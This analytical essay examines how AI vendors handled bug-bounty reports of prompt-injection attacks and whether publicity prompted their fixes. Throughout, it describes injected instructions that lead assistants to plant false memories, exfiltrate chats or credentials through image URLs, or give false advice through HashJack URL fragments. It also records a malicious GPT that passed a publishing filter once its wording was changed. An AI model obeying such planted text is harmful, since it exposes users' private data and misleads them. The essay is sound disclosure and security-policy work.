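The companies differ most on a false memory that leaks nothing. Google rewards attacks that change a victim's data or persistently manipulate the victim's AI environment, and a planted memory does both. Under OpenAI's safety rules, the researcher would also have to show harm. A memory that misstates the user's favorite color would probably not be enough, but Radware's altered medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice, would be much more persuasive. A researcher who reports a memory flaw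 to OpenAI therefore has a stronger case if the demonstration uses a memory that could hurt someone, even if a harmless one proves the same technical point.

Google's older rules required that victims could not see the injection, so the false memory would have been harder to accept as a vulnerability. A reviewer could have argued that the "Memory updated" notice made the change visible, although it did not show that a stranger had written the entry. SecurityWeek mentions no such condition for changes to a victim's data in its description of the newer rules.

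Either OpenAI program could cover the memory that leaked later chats. The injected document would fit the safety bounty. The Mac application's failure to check image addresses was an ordinary security flaw, and a researcher would benefit from reporting it as one because the security program pays more.

None of the three reports included a success rate, so a reviewer at OpenAI would have had to run more tests before accepting any of them under the safety program. The attack on Slack and the connected document that Rehberger used to plant memories in ChatGPT may well have worked most of the time. His web page attack was less reliable and might not have worked often enough to qualify.

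### Whether an attack should have to work half the time

Reviewers have a practical reason to want a threshold. Language models do strange things by chance, and a researcher may submit the one attempt in fifty that produced an alarming result. If an attack truly works at least half the time, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is at most:

0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001

If a reviewer reproduces the researcher's setup and the attack fails ten times, the reviewer can close the report with little risk of having missed an attack that met the rule's threshold. Without a threshold, ten failures would be much weaker grounds for closing it, because an attack that works 10% of the time will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

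But the success rate is a poor measure of harm. If an attack works with probability p on each of n users, the expected number of victims is n × p. Suppose an attacker puts an injection on a popular web page, and 1,000 people ask their assistants to summarize it. If the injection works 10% of the time, the expected number of victims is:

1,000 × 0.10 = 100

Another attack might work 60% of the time but reach only the 20 people at one small company, for an expected 12 victims. OpenAI's rule would accept this attack and exclude the web page attack, which has about eight times as many victims. The 900 failures on the web page do the attacker little harm, especially if the people targeted never notice them.

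The threshold also depends on what counts as one attempt. Suppose the attacker sends a victim seven emails, each with an injection that works 10% of the time, and the assistant reads them all. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52

The seven emails would pass the rule only if they are counted together. OpenAI requires in its announcement that "the behavior" be reproducible, and a researcher could fairly argue that the behavior is the whole attack, since a real attacker would send all seven. OpenAI could settle this by stating whether repeated messages count as one attack.

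Reports near the 50% threshold are hard to judge fairly. If an attack works exactly half the time and a reviewer tries it ten times, there is a 38% chance of fewer than five successes. An attack that works 60% of the time would fall short in about one in six such tests, but in only about 2% of tests with 100 attempts. OpenAI didn't specify a number of attempts when it announced the program, so a researcher with a borderline result should submit a long series of tests, including every failure.

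The rule will also exclude more attacks as models improve. In experiments by Pulipaka and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 7.5% of the false memories meant to influence its later actions. Some of those attacks might work nearly every time, but if a model resists most attempts at every attack, no report about it will show a 50% success rate. The weakness could still matter for a product with hundreds of millions of users, and a vendor that received no reports of it might wrongly conclude that the problem had gone away.

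Under its older abuse rules, Google paid less for unlikely attacks. Reviewers rated each report's impact and probability as high, medium or low. Impact included the number of users at risk, and probability included what the attacker needed beforehand and whether the victim was likely to notice.

| | High impact | Medium impact | Low impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High probability** | Up to $13,337 | $3,133.70 to $5,000 | $1,337 |
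| **Medium probability** | $3,133.70 to $5,000 | $1,337 | $100 to $500 |
| **Low probability** | $1,337 | $100 to $500 | Public credit only |

If Google had rated the injection on the popular web page as high impact and low probability, the researcher would have earned $1,337. Google wrote the scale for abuse in general and didn't specify how often a model must follow an injection for the probability to count as high. Reviewers would also have to estimate how many people an attack could reach, which is harder than counting successes. OpenAI could combine the two methods by keeping the 50% rule for most reports and accepting a lower rate when the researcher shows that one page or message could reach many users.

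Researchers can sometimes avoid the problem by testing the exfiltration channel without the model, as reviewers could have done for Claude and Notion. For ChatGPT, a researcher could have typed a request for an image from an outside server and shown that the Mac application loaded it without calling url_safe, a test that a reviewer could repeat in a minute.

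## Whether publicity, new evidence or a second review changed the decisions

Anthropic said that its existing program already covered the kind of leak Johann Rehberger reported in Claude, so it did not need a new rule to accept his report. A vendor could also have reversed a refusal because of publicity, new evidence or a second review, and each of these implies a different order of events.

- **Publicity.** The vendor stands by its refusal until the researcher publishes the attack, then changes course soon afterward.
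- **New evidence.** The vendor changes course after the researcher demonstrates something that the refused report did not, such as private data arriving on an outside server. This can happen before publication.
- **A second review.** Someone with more authority or information reads the same evidence and reaches a different decision, perhaps after an appeal. This can also happen before publication.

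Publicity, new evidence and a second review can overlap. A public post may contain clearer evidence than the private report, and it may reach an engineer who never saw that report. A reversal just after publication therefore suggests that publishing mattered, but not that embarrassment was the reason.

### The order of events in five disputes

In this table, a reversal means that the vendor accepted or fixed something after refusing a report about it.

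| Case | First disposition | Reason given | What happened before the reversal | Days from publication to reversal | What the vendor fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI, 2024 | Insufficient evidence, intended behavior | Members may search public channels | PromptArmor published the attack | 0 | The reported flaw, by a change Slack did not describe |
| ChatGPT memory, 2024 | Model safety issue | None published | Rehberger showed that a planted memory could leak later chats | The fix came about a week before publication | The leak, but not false memories |
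| Claude, 2025 | Out of scope | Model safety issue | Rehberger published the attack | 5 at most | Nothing at first, then uploads from Cowork by May 2026 |
| Notion AI, 2025 | Not applicable | None published | PromptArmor published the attack, and Notion learned of the report | 0 | Document edits that took effect before approval |
| Copilot, 2026 | Not a vulnerability | No boundary crossed, effects limited to the user's own session | No reversal | No reversal | No reported fix |

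### Reversals that followed publication

Slack and Notion each released a fix on the day PromptArmor published. Coincidence is a poor explanation. Suppose each company was going to fix its flaw anyway, on a random day within a 90-day period. The chance that both fixes would land on the day of publication is:

(1/90)² = 1/8,100

The real dates were not random, but publication almost certainly affected when these companies acted. It is harder to tell how.

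Slack knew on August 15 that PromptArmor intended to publish, but it still refused the report four days later, so the prospect of publicity was evidently not enough to change its decision. The post on August 20 may have increased the pressure, but it also gave Slack a finished explanation of the attack. Slack's earlier reply had discussed only the first video. Slack's statement mentions the post and then says the company began investigating "when we became aware of the report". The security team had received the private report six days before the post, so the post may have brought in people who had not seen it. Pressure, clearer evidence and new reviewers would all have arrived on the same day, so the dates don't show which of them led Slack to investigate.

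New evidence is less likely than publicity or a second review to explain Notion's reversal. PromptArmor lists no further submission between the closure on December 29 and publication on January 7. It also lists no appeal and no attempt to contact Notion except through HackerOne. The effects of publicity and a second review cannot be separated here. Low Orbit Security's *Radar #17* (2026) cites the case as proof of the value of public disclosure. PromptArmor's post brought the report to Notion's attention, but an email to the company's own engineers might have done the same. The post also reached fourth place on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, so Notion had a reason to act quickly even if its engineers would have accepted the report anyway.

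SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic reversed its decision after publication, which is consistent with publication having prompted a second review. Rehberger's account doesn't suggest that he had sent new evidence. A private appeal might have had the same result, but the report had been closed for at most five days before publication, so he had little time to find out.

### A fix that came before publication

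OpenAI fixed the ChatGPT leak on the Mac before Rehberger made the full attack public, so publicity for that attack cannot explain the fix. TechSpot credits his proof of concept and says OpenAI's developers paid attention to the second report after dismissing the first. The dates support this, since the fix came only after the June demonstration.

Publicity had already failed to get the problem fixed. The iPhone app remained exposed for about nine months after Rehberger's public warning on Embrace The Red, and attackers could still use documents to plant memories four months after he published that attack.

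The June report demonstrated a different harm, so OpenAI could accept it without changing its mind about false memories. The company may also have been planning before June to extend its check on image addresses to its other applications. Rehberger's conference talk on September 20 could have given OpenAI a deadline, but his timeline on Embrace The Red does not show whether the company knew about the talk.

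### The same image leak at Microsoft and OpenAI

Comparing vendors' decisions is more informative when the same researcher reports the same attack to each of them. In April 2023, Rehberger reported the image leak to Microsoft and OpenAI, whose chatbots would load images from any server.

Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* describes the test on Microsoft's chatbot. Rehberger put instructions on a web page, in a place where a stranger could have left a comment or bought an advertisement. Bing Chat followed them and, after two more turns of conversation, sent out a secret from elsewhere on the page.

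Rehberger reported this on April 8. Microsoft told him on June 15 that it had implemented a fix, although in a 2026 post on Embrace The Red he dates the fix to May. Microsoft had added a content security policy, which lists the sites the browser may load material from. Rehberger published the details only after the fix, so Microsoft acted without public pressure over his demonstration.

OpenAI received a report of the ChatGPT data leak on April 9 and triaged it as "won't fix", according to Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities in LLM apps (Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude)*. SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI called the behavior a feature it did not plan to address. Another researcher, Roman Samoilenko, had found the leak independently. It was public by April 14, when Willison (2023) linked to Samoilenko's account in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*. OpenAI added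 its first defense that December, after the leak had been public for eight months.

In November, after OpenAI had begun letting users build custom versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, Rehberger tried a more alarming demonstration. Embrace The Red's *Malicious ChatGPT Agents* describes a tic-tac-toe GPT he made that first prompted users for an email address and password, then sent both to his server in the URL of a hidden image. OpenAI's filter rejected the GPT when he tried to publish it, but accepted it after he changed some wording.

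Rehberger reported the GPT on November 13. OpenAI closed the report two days later as "Not Applicable" and did not answer two follow-up messages. He published his findings on December 12, and within days he noticed that ChatGPT's web application had begun checking image addresses.

The day before he noticed the check, he had demonstrated the leak live, with a consenting person as the victim. That demonstration probably didn't prompt the defense, because OpenAI would have had only a day to build a new service, connect the web application to it and release both. The December 12 post is a somewhat more likely cause. Willison linked to Embrace The Red's description of the defense on December 21, so OpenAI released it no more than nine days after the post, which is still fast for a company that had left the flaw open for eight months.

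Rehberger had also created many demonstrations during those months. If he had published one on the first day of every 30-day month, a defense released on a random day would have had about a 30% chance (9/30) of appearing within nine days after a demonstration, even if OpenAI had ignored them. The December dates are therefore weak evidence that publicity worked. GPTs may have mattered more, since they gave strangers a new way to put instructions into ChatGPT.

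The evidence OpenAI received was probably not the main reason it acted so much later than Microsoft, because other vendors accepted similar reports. Rehberger writes that Google and Anthropic fixed the same kind of leak in their chatbots. Microsoft also fixed it in a second product in 51 days, according to Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground*. As far as he could tell, that fix inserted a space into the Markdown for an image so that the application no longer treated it as an image.

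Microsoft handled reports through an established security response team, while OpenAI had no bug bounty program when Rehberger first wrote and dealt with him by email.

The two products also took in outside text differently. Bing Chat could read a malicious page that the user had open. In Samoilenko's attack on ChatGPT, the user had to copy text from the attacker's site, which secretly added instructions to the copied text, and paste it into the chat. OpenAI could reasonably have treated the attack as less urgent in April because the user had to paste the text, but that reason became weaker as OpenAI gave ChatGPT more ways to read outside content, including web browsing.

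### HashJack at Perplexity, Microsoft and Google

Cato Networks, a security company, carried out a similar comparison in 2025 with an attack it called HashJack. The text after a # sign in a web address, called the fragment, usually tells the browser which part of the page to show. The browser does not send the fragment to the website. But some AI assistants built into browsers receive the complete address in their prompt, so an attacker can write instructions in the fragment of a link to a genuine site.

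Simonovich (2025), in *Cato CTRL Threat Research*, describes tests of HashJack on five products. It did not work on Claude for Chrome or OpenAI's Atlas browser, but it worked on the other three. Perplexity's Comet browser, which could act on the user's behalf, sent account details to an outside server when a user of a demonstration banking site asked about a loan. Microsoft's Copilot for Edge and Google's Gemini for Chrome did not leak data in the tests, but they gave false advice and displayed the attacker's links. Edge asked for confirmation before opening such a link, and Chrome often turned it into a Google search.

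Perplexity's decision changed twice before Cato published. Bugcrowd closed the report on August 19 as "Not Applicable" because it could not identify a security impact. Cato sent more attack scenarios two days later, and Bugcrowd reopened the report and marked it as reproducible, probably because of the new evidence. Nothing more happened for 50 days. On October 10 Perplexity acknowledged that it had mishandled the report and gave it the highest priority, apparently after a second review by someone at the company. It completed the fix on November 18, a week before publication.

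Neither step required publicity, although Perplexity may have expected Cato to publish eventually. Cato did not publish its original submission, so readers cannot tell how much the additional scenarios contributed.

HashJack had similar effects on Microsoft's and Google's assistants, so these two companies provide the closer comparison. Microsoft received the report on August 20, confirmed it in September, and reported a fix on October 27. Google's engineers reproduced the behavior within two days but did not treat it as a vulnerability. At Google's direction, Cato filed a second report with the company's abuse program, which closed it on October 3 as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)". Google had not fixed the behavior when Cato published on November 25.

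Publicity cannot explain this difference, since both companies decided before there was any. The same researchers also reported the attack to both companies at nearly the same time. At Google, a second program reviewed the issue, but neither program accepted it as a vulnerability.

The companies differed in what they were willing to fix. Simonovich told Help Net Security (*New “HashJack” attack can hijack AI browsers and assistants*) that Google did not regard control over a model's output as a security vulnerability, even if the output was harmful. Google called the effect social engineering, meaning that the attacker deceives a person instead of breaching a security boundary. Google has some basis for this, because the attacker in Gemini gained no access to data, only a more believable way to deceive the user, much like the phishing link problem that was fixed in Slack AI.

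Microsoft's criteria also give no severity rating to influence on the output, yet Microsoft fixed HashJack and said it had looked for similar attacks. A vendor can choose to remove a behavior even if its own rules do not require a fix, so a fix does not prove that the vendor now regards the behavior as a vulnerability.

### Refusals that survived publicity

Publishing an attack does not guarantee a fix. John Russell's findings on Copilot received attention in January 2026, but there is no sign that Microsoft changed its decision. Anthropic also stood by its refusal to fix Claude Desktop extensions despite press coverage, and early publicity about ChatGPT's image leak brought no change for eight months.

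Researchers also don't always need to publish their findings to have a decision reconsidered. Besides Perplexity, Cursor reopened two reports on its sandbox after researchers appealed to its security staff. OpenAI reopened Adam Uzonyi's report of apparent medical data after an internal review.

Publicity seems to have worked best when the attack already met a standard the vendor accepted. The attacks on Slack, Notion and Claude sent private data to an outsider, so the company had little reason to defend its refusal once the right person looked at the evidence. Russell's demonstrations did not expose another user's data, so more attention would not have supplied what Microsoft said was missing. The main exception is the ChatGPT image leak, which OpenAI left open even though it exposed private conversations.

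### Reopened reports without a fix

Reopening a rejected report does not always lead to a fix. Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* describes a flaw in the coding tool Cursor that did not involve prompt injection. On Windows, Cursor would run a program named git.exe found in a project's main folder without asking the user. HackerOne first closed the report as informative and out of scope. After Mindgard objected, HackerOne reopened the report, reproduced the flaw and passed the details to Cursor. More than six months after Mindgard's first report, the flaw was still present in the latest version Mindgard had tested.

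Similarly, the upload flaw reappeared in Anthropic's Cowork after the company had accepted Rehberger's report. In March 2026, researchers disclosed the Claudy Day attack, which also sent data out through Anthropic's Files API. Apostol (2026), in *The Claudy Day Vulnerability Chains Prompt Injection, Open Redirects, and Data Exfiltration*, reported on March 18 that Anthropic had patched the injection flaw but was still working on the other weaknesses, 139 days after accepting Rehberger's report.

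Publicity may have done more to get products fixed than to get vendors to reclassify reports as vulnerabilities. Anthropic was updating Cowork within days of PromptArmor's demonstration, according to Apostol, but Cowork was a new preview, and Anthropic might have been about to change it anyway.

### Why published disputes are a biased sample

Researchers have more reason to write about a refusal that led to a public fight than about one that a polite email resolved. This can make publicity look more important than it is. Suppose vendors wrongly refuse 100 reports:

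- They fix 30 of the flaws after a private appeal, and researchers write about 6 of these cases.
- They fix another 15 after the researcher publishes the attack, and all 15 cases are public.
- They never fix the remaining 55.

Counting only public reversals probably overstates how often they follow publication, because vendors that quietly correct a mistake rarely announce it. Suppose vendors reversed 45 decisions, 15 of them after publication, and only 21 reversals became public, including those 15. The public record would then show that 71% of reversals followed publication, when the true share was 33%.

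Justified refusals also rarely become public. A researcher who learns that a supposed leak was an ordinary search has little reason to publish the exchange. Readers therefore cannot use the famous disputes to estimate how often vendors refuse valid reports.

Most of the detailed timelines come from researchers, some of whom work for companies that sell related products. PromptArmor advertises its service for monitoring AI vendors at the end of its Slack post. Simonovich recommends Cato's own products as protection against HashJack. Commercial interests may affect which attacks a company publishes and how dangerous it makes them sound. They are less likely to affect dates that the vendor could easily contradict, and Slack's statement confirms the dates of both the post and the patch.

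Secondhand accounts can introduce errors. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic's Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) places the original flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but Embrace The Red describes an attack on the code interpreter in Claude's chat product. TecnetOne, which was not a party to the dispute, gives the fullest account of Microsoft's answer to Russell.

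A vendor may also have been working on a fix when it refused the report. Microsoft usually excludes from its AI bounties any category of vulnerability for which it is "actively investigating broad mitigations". A researcher refused under that rule could publish and see a fix the next week, even though the engineers had started months earlier. The researcher would reasonably suspect that publication had caused the fix, and only the vendor's internal records could show otherwise.

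### Data that would settle the question

HackerOne and Bugcrowd hold much of the necessary data because they record changes in a report's status for many vendors. They could publish anonymized histories of every closed report that alleged a data leak, including reports that never became public. Each history would need to include:

- every change of disposition, with its date and whether a contractor or the vendor made it;
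- any evidence the researcher added after the first closure;
- the date on which the researcher warned the vendor about publication, and the date of publication;
- the dates on which engineers began work on a fix and released it.

The date engineers began work is especially important. If Slack's engineers had started on August 17, for example, the August 20 post could not have caused the work, though it might have sped up the release. Vendors would have to supply this date, since a bounty platform may have only the label and the final message.

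Even with complete histories, comparing published and unpublished reports would not isolate the effect of publicity, because researchers are more likely to publish serious flaws and vendors are more likely to fix those flaws either way. An analyst would have to compare reports of similar severity, ideally ones sent to the same company.

A vendor could measure the effect of a second review more directly with an experiment. It could randomly select 200 closed, unpublished reports of data leaks and give them to engineers who knew the product but not the earlier decisions. If the engineers accepted 20, a second review alone would have reversed 10% of the closures. Even if the experiment did not settle the argument about publicity, the vendor would learn of 20 flaws it had to fix.

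A similar test could separate the effect of new evidence from that of publicity. One group of reviewers would read the researcher's original submission, and another would read the later public account with its publication date and any mention of press coverage removed. If the second group accepted many more reports, the cause would be better evidence or a clearer explanation. Researchers could make this test possible by publishing their original submissions, such as the first video PromptArmor sent to Slack, once the flaw is fixed.
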